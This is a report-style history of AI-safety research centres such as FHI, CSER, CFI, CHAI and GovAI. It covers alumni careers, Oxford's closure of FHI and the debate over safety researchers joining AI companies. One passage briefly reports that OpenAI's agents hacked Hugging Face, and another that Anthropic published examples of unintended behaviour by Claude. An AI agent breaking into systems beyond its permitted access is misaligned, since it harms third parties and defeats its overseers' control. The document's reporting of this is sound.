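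Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He joined Anthropic the same month. In December 2025, MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, listed him as co-lead of the Alignment Science team in its biography *Jan Leike*. By September 2026 the press was calling his colleague Evan Hubinger the alignment science lead, so Leike's role may have changed, or the two may have shared the lead.

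Three of the twelve went to Google DeepMind. Shah, a former CHAI student, joined after finishing his doctorate in 2020. Dafoe left Oxford for the company in 2021. Dragan, a founding professor of CHAI, joined in early 2024 while on leave from her Berkeley post. She and Shah both worked on safety at the company.

Brundage went from FHI to OpenAI in 2018. He left in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely, and in January 2026 he launched a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

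Some of the centres' senior people took industry jobs outside safety. Zoubin Ghahramani, CFI's first deputy director, became Uber's chief scientist in 2017 and moved to Google in 2020. Pieter Abbeel, a founding member of CHAI, was leading Amazon's research on its most advanced models by the end of 2025. A list of alumni in important jobs could easily include both men, though their moves would not normally count as successes for a centre on AI risk.

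### Government and policy

Jade Leung trained as a civil engineer in New Zealand and took a master's degree in environmental policy at Cambridge. At Oxford she helped found FHI's governance programme, was its first head of research and partnerships, and in 2019 finished a doctoral thesis on who would govern AI. She then led governance work at OpenAI. In October 2023 she joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and as its chief technology officer she oversaw tests for dangerous abilities in new models. She was the prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 until September 2026, when the government made her vice chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI taskforce.

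Leung probably has more direct influence over government policy than anyone else the centres trained. She gained that influence after working at a company, which gave her experience that a purely academic career would not have.

Anderljung stayed with the governance programme when it became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. He had earlier worked on secondment in the British Cabinet Office, and in 2024 and 2025 he was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Sandberg says several of FHI's junior researchers also went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy.

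Whittlestone moved from CFI to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that had already brought many of the same people together. Whittlestone, Leung, Anderljung, Toby Ord of FHI, Haydn Belfield of CSER and others wrote its 2021 report *Future Proof*, on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech. Researchers who joined any of these centres got to know people at the others, and this network may have helped their careers as much as anything they learned.

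### Universities and new non-profits

Of the twelve, only Hadfield-Menell took an ordinary academic post as his next job. He has been at MIT since 2021 and supervises doctoral students there. Such posts are scarce, but a professor can add more researchers to the field than someone working at a company, because a professor may train a dozen or more students over a career.

Gleave and Evans set up research organisations outside universities. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI in 2022, around the end of his doctorate, and its researchers look for weaknesses in AI systems that seem to work well. Evans's group, Truthful AI, is in Berkeley, and he is an affiliate of CHAI. A small non-profit can hire without a host faculty's approval, which must have appealed to anyone who had worked at FHI.

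Grace runs AI Impacts, which collects evidence about the future of AI and is best known for its surveys of researchers.

The older members of FHI had scattered by November 2024, according to Ough. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company that aims to build fundamentally safe AI, and Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Eric Drexler was still writing about AI strategy.

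### Training or selection

The centres chose a few people from many applicants, most of whom already cared about the subject. Some of those chosen would have entered the field anyway, so a list of successful alumni does not show that a centre trained them.

If eight of a programme's ten scholars later work on AI safety, but so do six of ten equally good applicants it rejected, the programme has added about two people to the field. To measure this, a centre would have to track the applicants it nearly accepted. None of the four centres seems to have published such a comparison, so the only evidence comes from individual careers.

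Several of the most prominent researchers at FHI had already chosen their subject when they arrived. Dafoe had outlined the field of AI governance at Yale before he moved to Oxford, where he did much of the training himself. Brundage was already studying AI policy as a doctoral student in Arizona. Leike had written a thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning under Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical model of a perfectly general AI. FHI gave all three a job and good colleagues when hardly anyone else would.

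The evidence that the centres trained their researchers is stronger for Leung, who came from engineering and environmental policy and left Oxford as a specialist in AI governance. Shah began his doctorate in programming languages and switched to AI safety in 2017. He made that decision himself, but the switch would have been very hard without professors willing to supervise it, and CHAI was one of the few places that had them at the time.

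FHI's doctoral scholarships went to students whose work was already close to the institute's. This looks more like selection than influence, though the money and the contact with other researchers may have drawn some of them closer.

CHAI has the best claim to have trained its alumni, since a doctorate takes years and teaches testable skills. FHI was probably more important as a first employer and meeting place than as a place to train. It may also have brought people into the field several years earlier than they would have come on their own, which matters a good deal if AI is advancing quickly.

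Crediting FHI for the later work of people who stayed only briefly is harder to defend. Ough writes that Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback "after a period at FHI". The order is correct, but the period was a six-month fellowship, and Leike did the work at DeepMind with researchers from OpenAI. His MATS biography lists his doctorate, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not FHI.

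Grace and Paul Christiano had started AI Impacts by early 2015, before Grace worked with Evans and Dafoe on the survey of AI researchers. Ough also mistakenly traces the organisation to a project that Grace began with Evans and others at FHI, which did collaborate on the survey.

Sandberg includes Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper on economic growth and existential risk among FHI's research and notes that Aschenbrenner was an intern at the time. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford institute, published it as a working paper. Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI and then founded a hedge fund that invests in AI companies and managed $45 billion at its peak.

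### The argument over working for AI companies

People who defend the move into companies say that safety researchers should work where the models are. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that develops methods and data for training Claude, the company's model, and ways to test it. In October 2026 the team published examples of unintended behaviour by Claude, some of it during use inside the company. An academic could not have gathered the internal examples, because outsiders do not see how a company uses its own models.

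Even the centres' main funder lost people this way. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in the autumn of 2025, after nearly seven years, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A philosopher can work anywhere and write about how an AI should behave, but only a company that trains a leading model can try to make the model behave that way.

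Critics overstate the loss when they say the companies have emptied the universities, but the centres did lose people. The loss is largest when a professor leaves, because students lose a supervisor and the field loses the people that supervisor would have trained. CHAI started with eight senior researchers, and at least three of them, Dragan, Abbeel and Satinder Singh Baveja, later took jobs at large technology companies. CHAI continued to train students, however, and for many junior people at the British centres the alternative to a company job was another short contract, if they could get one.

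Another objection is that safety researchers lend a company credibility. Customers and governments may assume that a company with a famous safety team is careful, whether or not its managers listen to the team. Leike evidently concluded that OpenAI's managers did not listen enough. But people took his warning seriously partly because he had worked there.

Some commentators go further and say the companies promote fears of catastrophe to sell their products or win favourable regulation. In reply, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and her colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The survey is good evidence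 against the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't address whether a safety team makes its employer look safer than it is.

The argument became much sharper in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Others had left with similar warnings, but according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the new development was that important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. One of them was Hubinger, who stayed at the company. He said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

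Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) two weeks after leaving that team, when he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Benton argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. The old race model describes the same problem.

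On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create deep learning, told people in these companies who put safety first to leave. In his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says he does not judge those who stay, and admits that they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. But he thinks their work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of releasing the next model. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as they could.

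Bengio has a stake in the matter, because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says it needs people. He also has something to offer them, as Canada and Germany have recently committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, over ten times the total Open Philanthropy granted to Berkeley for CHAI. A researcher who left a company in 2017 would have had almost nowhere comparable to go.

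His advice risks leaving the least worried people in charge of safety, because the most worried would leave. That might be worth it if enough of them left to slow a company down, but a person who resigns alone is easy to replace. The choice also depends on the job. Someone who trains a company's models to be honest would lose access to those models by leaving, and could no longer do most of that work. People who test models or write policy have better alternatives. In August 2026, shortly before Benton's move, METR published its own investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

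## Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, 2020–2024

All four centres lost people to companies and governments, but the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could rarely replace them after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. The university closed the institute in April 2024. The faculty has never given a detailed account of its side. Most of the evidence comes from FHI's staff, who had reason to blame Oxford, though several also blame the institute.

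| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the faculty, and FHI wins its £13.3 million award |
| Late 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | FHI's governance team leaves Oxford |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses |
| 9 January 2023 | Nick Bostrom apologises for a racist email he sent in 1996 |
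| August 2023 | The university ends its investigation in Bostrom's favour |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |

### The years of the freeze

The freeze shocked FHI's staff, according to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). A lack of money was not the cause, since much of the 2018 award remained unspent. The pandemic, which led many universities to stop hiring in 2020, can't fully explain the freeze either. A university that is short of money has no reason to stop an institute from raising more, and the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, kept recruiting.

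The faculty occasionally allowed an exception after negotiation, but FHI shrank steadily. It lost its lead researchers, most of its junior ones, and the whole governance team, which had been its largest. Tanya Singh, who had held several of the senior administrative jobs, left in June 2022. By then FHI had only as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Sandberg says FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

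During the pandemic FHI had moved to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar non-profits. Boxes stayed unopened for months. Senior staff came in less often, and the seminars dwindled. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death".

The senior staff discussed several ways to save FHI. Bostrom could have gone on directing the research while a chief executive took over the management. The institute could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, moved to the physics department, or left the university altogether. None of these things happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, but have not produced public evidence of it.

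Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Bostrom, who was in the Alps at the time working on a book, later said the news was a relief because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

### Oxford's explanation

The university gave its first public statement to Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. A LessWrong discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, reproduces it. Oxford called the decision "difficult", thanked the researchers for an important contribution, and said it expected others at the university to continue the work. When Ough sent a detailed list of questions, Oxford replied with a slightly different statement, saying that it regularly considered the best structures for its research and had decided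 to close FHI after doing so. Timpson declined to be interviewed.

Neither statement gives a reason. Bostrom says the university told him it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, which presumably means enough administrative staff, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Sandberg also complains of the faculty's limited administrative capacity, so the two sides more or less agree on this point, but they disagree about why FHI needed so much administration.

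### Oxford's paperwork

FHI's staff attributed the closure to the university's rules. One of its administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account at the faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Bostrom wanted to hire people quickly, work with companies and hold conferences without asking permission each time. He told Ough that the faculty had "a very different cultural mindset". He said the philosophers would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy, wait forty years for that person to retire, and then appoint another. FHI changed research direction every few years and needed different people each time.

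The delays sometimes did damage. A former member of the team said that FHI lost a recruit because of one. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI, and he wanted to extend it to medium-range global forecasts, which might have given warning of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers. The extension never happened. A philosophy faculty probably had no quick way to hire software engineers, and the warning would have been useful only before a second wave began.

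Every former member Ough interviewed for his earlier article on FHI believed that the freezes and similar measures were meant to stifle the institute. Bostrom complained of rules and procedures "instituted to throw sand into the gears", and wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

Several people said that relations got worse after Timpson became chair in 2018, and the freeze did follow two years later. But 2018 was also the year of FHI's largest grant, and the year it started the Research Scholars Programme and its doctoral scholarships. The institute was suddenly creating far more work for the faculty's administrators, and any new chair might have tightened the rules without being hostile to it. It is therefore not possible to tell from the dates alone whether the new chair or the new money made relations worse.

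Slow administration does not fully explain the closure either. Oxford was slow long before 2020, and the Global Priorities Institute, under the same faculty, outlasted FHI.

### FHI's own conduct

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran much of FHI's administration in the early 2010s, thought the institute had caused much of the trouble itself. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that during his time there it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He admired its intellectual independence, but thought that an institute with strange ideas ought to be easy to deal with in other respects, and that FHI often fought over administrative matters unrelated to its ideas.

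Most of the known offences were minor. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Ough describes one case in which FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Such a lapse would not be enough to close an institute, but FHI was constantly asking for exceptions, and each one gave administrators a reason to refuse its next request.

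FHI made a more serious misjudgement when it bypassed the faculty and asked Open Philanthropy, its main funder, to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff say the request was badly received. It must have looked as though a rich donor was telling the university how to run a department.

Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a period well before the freeze and before Timpson became chair, so his account is evidence against the idea that the relationship was good until 2018. It does not explain why the faculty put up with FHI for so long and then acted in 2020.

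### Papers and ideas

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought that the faculty and FHI valued different things. He told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other academics cited, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

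The gap between FHI and the philosophy faculty that housed it probably widened as FHI's funding grew. The early pressure to write conventional papers had at least given FHI's researchers something in common with the faculty. Open Philanthropy's money removed most of that pressure, and FHI came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

The Global Priorities Institute is the best evidence for Bowerman's view. It had close ties to effective altruism and studied how to improve the long-term future, but Ough called it "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible". But this is only one comparison, and the institute may simply have been easier to deal with.

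However, the faculty had submitted FHI's work on AI to the 2021 research assessment, so it placed some value on ideas that might improve the world, even if only for the credit they brought.

In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader sympathised with Oxford, saying that the line between research and activism at FHI had blurred. The reader's example was a proposal for a national institute for biological security, which the reader thought did not belong in a university. Another replied that social scientists often publish policy proposals, many of them far more controversial, and that a biosecurity plan was unlikely to have embarrassed anyone during a pandemic. The reply seems right, since universities generally like governments to take up their research.

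Oxford does not seem to have objected to FHI's subject either. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more classical philosophy.

### Bostrom's management

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. The tone was gentle, and he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership. But he thought Bostrom delegated badly and was unwilling to put much effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

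Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Cotton-Barratt later said he had hoped it would help FHI improve. Bostrom accepted that Cotton-Barratt meant well, but called the letter "a bit of a facepalm" and thought it had set the institute back administratively by about a year.

Accounts of Bostrom's working habits support the criticism. He worked from the afternoon into the small hours, so he was seldom around when the faculty's administrators were. Singh, who was his assistant for part of her five years at FHI, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in that time. By all accounts he spent little time on relations with the faculty, because he wanted to protect himself and his researchers from distractions. This may have suited an institute of four people, but when FHI was much larger, it left nobody senior to look after the institute's standing in Oxford.

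Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, was harsher, saying that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs that things were going wrong. She told Ough that one might want stubbornness in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political environment.

Cotton-Barratt wrote his letter after the freeze, so the letter cannot have caused it. It is still valuable evidence because he was a senior member of the institute who thought well of its work, and he wrote it more than two years before the closure, so he could not have shaped his account to fit that outcome. The habits he described were also much older than the letter.

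FHI's staff had foreseen some of this. In 2019 they held a brainstorming session on risks to the institute, adding ideas to a shared document and voting on them. Apparently the document stayed private and nobody else read it. Many people suggested some form of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze. Another popular entry was that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents that nobody else read.

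### FTX and the 1996 email

Critics in the press focused on scandal. *The Guardian* reported the closure of an "institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher" and recounted the troubles of effective altruism.

The worst of these was FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who had become a billionaire in his twenties and planned to give away huge sums, much of it to benefit the long-term future. In the summer of 2022, people from Trajan House, including some of FHI's staff, were constantly travelling to and from the Bahamas, where he was based. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who hesitated to get involved. FTX collapsed that November, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers. The team running its charitable fund resigned on 10 November, as Beckstead and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022).

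Two months later Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, once a supporter of these ideas and by then one of their best-known critics, was likely to publish an email Bostrom had written in 1996. He had sent it, aged 23, to a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had written that Black people were more stupid than white people and that he thought this was true. He denied disliking Black people, and used a racial slur to show how he thought others would hear the sentence. By his own account, he had apologised within 24 hours.

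On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted the email on Twitter for Bostrom, with a new apology in which Bostrom completely repudiated "this disgusting email". Bostrom wrote that it was deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care led to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in skills and cognitive capacity. He said it was outside his expertise whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Critics objected to both the email and the apology, and Torres took them as evidence that concern for the far future was a cover for eugenics. Some of FHI's staff disapproved too, and one former member called the apology "insensitive".

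The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. When the staff asked what would happen to the institute, the university reportedly refused to discuss it with anyone but Bostrom, the director. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

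The freeze began about two years before FTX's collapse or Bostrom's apology, so neither can have caused it. A participant in *FHI has shut down yesterday* who had been consulted in an earlier review of FHI's position at Oxford says that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the email came out.

Either event may still have affected the final decision. The faculty decided against renewing the contracts only a few months after Bostrom came back. He asked whether the email had anything to do with it, and says the university told him it had not. The denial is weak evidence, because Oxford had just cleared him over the email and would have found it awkward to admit if that was a reason for closing his institute.

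The email probably did more harm through the suspension. For much of 2023, FHI had no director who could negotiate with the faculty or arrange a move elsewhere, when it badly needed one. FTX's collapse may also have made a move harder, because FHI would have needed donors after leaving Oxford and one of the most promising had just disappeared. This is less certain, since Open Philanthropy might have paid for a move anyway.

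Ties to effective altruism cannot have been enough to get an institute closed. William MacAskill, who had helped to found the movement, worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which stayed open. Some people nevertheless suspected that Oxford disliked effective altruism in general, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought the university had "a weird beef" with the movement.

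### An institute too large for its faculty

Sandberg gave his own explanation for the closure in a passage that readers of *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quoted. He compared Oxford to a coral reef, built up haphazardly over centuries and full of small holes where colourful fish can hide. He described FHI as one of these fish, which "grew too big for its hole" and could then either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

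In the same discussion, someone who had heard gossip about the closure said much of the friction came from the governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, because both hired many junior people and the university disliked this. Another participant, who knew something of the matter, objected that this was only a small part of the story. The gossip is weak evidence by itself, but it points to something that had changed shortly before the freeze.

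Growth best explains the date of the freeze. FHI had roughly doubled in the few years before the pandemic. Every appointment and grant went through the same faculty office, and a grant that took FHI 308 emails must have taken the office many as well. A faculty that could not keep up would naturally stop the institute from taking on more people and money. Growth also made Bostrom's neglect of the faculty and FHI's reputation for breaking small rules more serious than they had been when he had three researchers.

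Growth is a much worse explanation for the closure. By the summer of 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size, and it kept shrinking. If the amount of work had been the only problem, the freeze would have solved it, yet the university still told Bostrom it lacked the capacity to manage what was left. Oxford may have meant that FHI took more effort than other institutes of its size. By late 2023 the university probably also saw little reason to make that effort for an institute that had lost most of its researchers and been in the news over a racist email.

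At FHI's "wake" in an Oxford pub, Ord told its friends that its end had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than necessary. This seems right for the closure. The freeze, which did most of the damage, takes fewer causes to explain. FHI had grown quickly inside a faculty and had done little to earn its goodwill.

### Sandberg's advice

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute complained of "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty and mentioned no faults of its own. Sandberg was franker in his final report, which says that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound, and was slow to change how it organised itself. A group of forty needs structure that a handful of people can mostly do without, and he thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to add it gradually without becoming bureaucratic itself.

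He also has advice for anyone who wants to found a similar institute:

- Look for long-term money with few restrictions on the subject, which he considers more valuable than a large sum.
- Work on important topics before they become fashionable, and stay with them.
- Put up with eccentrics, and hold meetings mainly to discuss ideas.
- Hire people from many disciplines, and do not insist on a conventional academic career.
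- Find administrators who are curious about the research and understand what it is for.
- Protect researchers from the university's bureaucracy, but keep on good terms with the university, with help from people who know how its other parts think.

Much of Sandberg's advice describes what FHI did, but FHI got the last point wrong. That point is also the hardest to follow, because somebody has to do the paperwork that researchers are spared. At FHI this fell to a few administrators. Bostrom praises their "heroic efforts" and says that Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end. No institute should plan to depend on that. When she left, nobody at FHI could do the same, and the freeze made it hard to hire anyone. A founder who took Sandberg's advice would need to spend much more on administration than FHI did, and to start before the institute grew.

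Sandberg quotes a member of FHI who doubted that anybody could copy it from a list like this. The member thought FHI had worked because of a few rare people and the way they thought together, and that an administrator who reproduced only its structure would gain nothing. Sandberg thinks a founder should first ask which topics are important and let the answer shape everything else. He is sad that FHI closed and believes it could have achieved far more. But he takes some comfort that it did not outlive its purpose, as organisations often do, and keep using money that others could have spent better.

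His most questionable advice is to keep hiring people on contracts of two or three years. His reason is that Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. But few academics will give up a permanent post for a short contract, especially if they have families to support. Such academics are often the people who know a university well enough to keep an institute out of trouble. Short contracts also made FHI vulnerable once it had quarrelled with its host faculty, which could get rid of the researchers by letting their contracts run out.

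## What became of the other centres, 2020 to December 2026

Of the four university centres, only the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) has closed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are still at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is still at Berkeley. But by December 2026, CFI and CHAI had reached the end of the long grants that paid for much of their work. By then, FHI's former governance team had grown as large as FHI was at its peak.

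### A new institute at Cambridge

In November 2023, around the time Oxford's philosophy faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts, Cambridge opened the Institute for Technology and Humanity, bringing together CSER, CFI and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI. That centre builds AI systems, including programs that let people with severe disabilities type with their eyes.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity belongs to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, so CSER and CFI, unlike FHI, do not have to answer to a philosophy faculty. The institute describes itself as an umbrella under which each centre continues its own work. The centres share a building and an institute manager. The institute's *People* page listed 53 people in 2026, including administrators. Stephen Cave, who had run CFI since 2016, was the institute's first director and is now its co-director.

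The centres also taught much more. CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year when the institute opened, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023). The course's students included people from large technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service. CFI had just launched a second master's degree, on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms.

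A degree can make a centre more secure because somebody has to teach it every year, with or without a research grant. The institute later recruited six academics to teach across its three centres.

### CSER's directors and its master's degree

CSER had no ten-year grant like CFI's, and it needed outside money even to hire a director. Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, took over from the interim director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in July 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* page, the institute gave CSER a $1 million grant, and its support had paid for a five-year directorship.

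Connelly had led a research programme at Columbia on threats to the planet. He thought nuclear war was closer than at any time since the end of the Cold War. He also considered government secrecy a risk in itself, because AI researchers could learn more from the early history of nuclear weapons if less of it were still classified. One of his ideas was to use machine learning to search millions of declassified documents and see whether small details together revealed the larger picture.

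He served less than two years of the five-year directorship. By November 2024 Columbia had offered him a post as vice dean for AI initiatives, and CSER was advertising for a successor. The successor's post was for one year at first and could be part-time. It is unclear what happened to the rest of the money for the directorship.

Twelve years after its founders announced it, CSER still did not have a secure place at Cambridge. *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), its advertisement for the directorship, said the post might become permanent, but only if the centre's new master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience succeeded. The director would also have to help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

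S.M. Amadae, a political scientist with a permanent post at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. She still held the directorship in 2026, having stayed longer than the one year first offered. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page lists her subjects as nuclear war, collective action on climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She had earlier written about machine learning and nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin of CSER. In May 2026 Cambridge helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons, and Amadae warned that a new arms race might be under way.

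CSER has therefore had two directors in a row whose main concerns include nuclear war. It still studies AI, and Avin still works there, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's research programme on the future of AI is now part of CFI, in keeping with the division of labour that the two centres planned in 2016.

The master's degree took its first students in October 2025. Two months later Cambridge advertised for a fixed-term assistant professor to teach on it and do research at CSER, at £47,389 to £59,966 a year (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)*, 2025). It will probably take several years of admissions to show whether the course can support a permanent director.

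### CFI after the Leverhulme grant

No single grant of similar size seems to have replaced the £10 million that the Leverhulme Trust gave CFI for its first ten years. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites gifts from individuals and partnerships with companies. CFI now appears to rely on teaching income, project grants and donations. These are less secure than a ten-year grant, but they do not all run out at once.

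CFI studies whether AI companies treat people fairly and whether their systems are safe. If it took money from those companies, its researchers might hesitate to criticise them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised the same objection to the field's reliance on wealthy donors, although philanthropists, unlike AI companies, do not usually sell the products that the researchers assess.

The centre continues to study a wide range of subjects, including automated warfare, machine consciousness, feminist approaches to AI and the effects of AI on democracy. It still has partners at Imperial College London and Berkeley, but no longer at Oxford. Its best-known recent result is probably ADeLe, a method for predicting where a model will fail.

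Cave remains academic director, and Rachel Adams has joined him as executive director. Adams founded the Global Center on AI Governance and helped lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*. She writes mostly about AI and global inequality, so her appointment continues CFI's move towards studying the social effects of AI.

Some of its staff also have ordinary academic titles. Claire Benn, for example, is an associate professor and directs a master's programme, and the psychologist Lucius Caviola is a university assistant professor. Caviola came from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has since closed.

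### CHAI at Berkeley

CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and did not need to find a new host. Its director, Stuart Russell, is a former chair of the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences.

In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its funding for CHAI for five years, which was due to last until 2026. Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that CHAI relied on gifts from independent donors. It held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, when the US National Science Foundation paid for a meeting of 51 people on provably safe AI systems. CHAI does not seem to have announced another grant as large as the one from 2021. It evidently still had money in June 2026, when it invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, held over four days on the Californian coast.

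In the year to April 2023, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers. Two new students joined and four finished their doctorates, going on to Google DeepMind, a postdoctoral post at Berkeley, a professorship at Carnegie Mellon University, and FAR.AI. In the year's most striking result, CHAI's researchers and their colleagues beat programs that played the board game Go better than any human, using a strategy that no person would have fallen for. A system can therefore be far better than people at a task and still fail in a way that its ordinary results give no reason to expect.

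CHAI's *Our People* lists ten professors, including Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, two recent arrivals at Berkeley who use machine learning to study health and society. The list overstates the centre's senior staff, because it includes Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who both took jobs at technology companies. One entry still includes a notice of a professor's move to Princeton in July 2018.

CHAI has also taken on more subjects. Its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) still lists assistance games as a topic, alongside safeguards for language models, formal verification and AI governance. AssistanceZero, the 2025 Minecraft assistant, came from the older work on assistance games.

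Since 2022 Russell has also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, and he helped to start the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Policy work already took up much of his time before then. In the first half of 2023 he met officials at 10 Downing Street, the US State Department and the French finance ministry, among others.

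His progress report also credits him with a major part in getting recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act. This classification appeared in a draft but not in the final law.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit, employs an assistant who handles Russell's travel, events and press work. This spares the university some of the administration that FHI's host faculty found burdensome. Russell himself would be harder to replace, and CHAI has never had to change its director.

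### GovAI as an independent organisation

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford University in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. It kept an office in the city until April 2025, when it moved to King's Cross in London. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization", probably because another charity had handled its finances until 2024.

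GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 a year earlier, and six more were due to start in January. It spent $11.9 million that year, nearly twice as much as in 2024 and many times what FHI was spending in 2017. Its director is Ben Garfinkel, who took his doctorate at Oxford, and its board includes Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toby Ord, formerly of FHI.

GovAI's main programme for new researchers is a three-month fellowship, which attracted 18,000 applications for about 80 places in 2025. GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later, though much of that may be because the fellowship is so selective.

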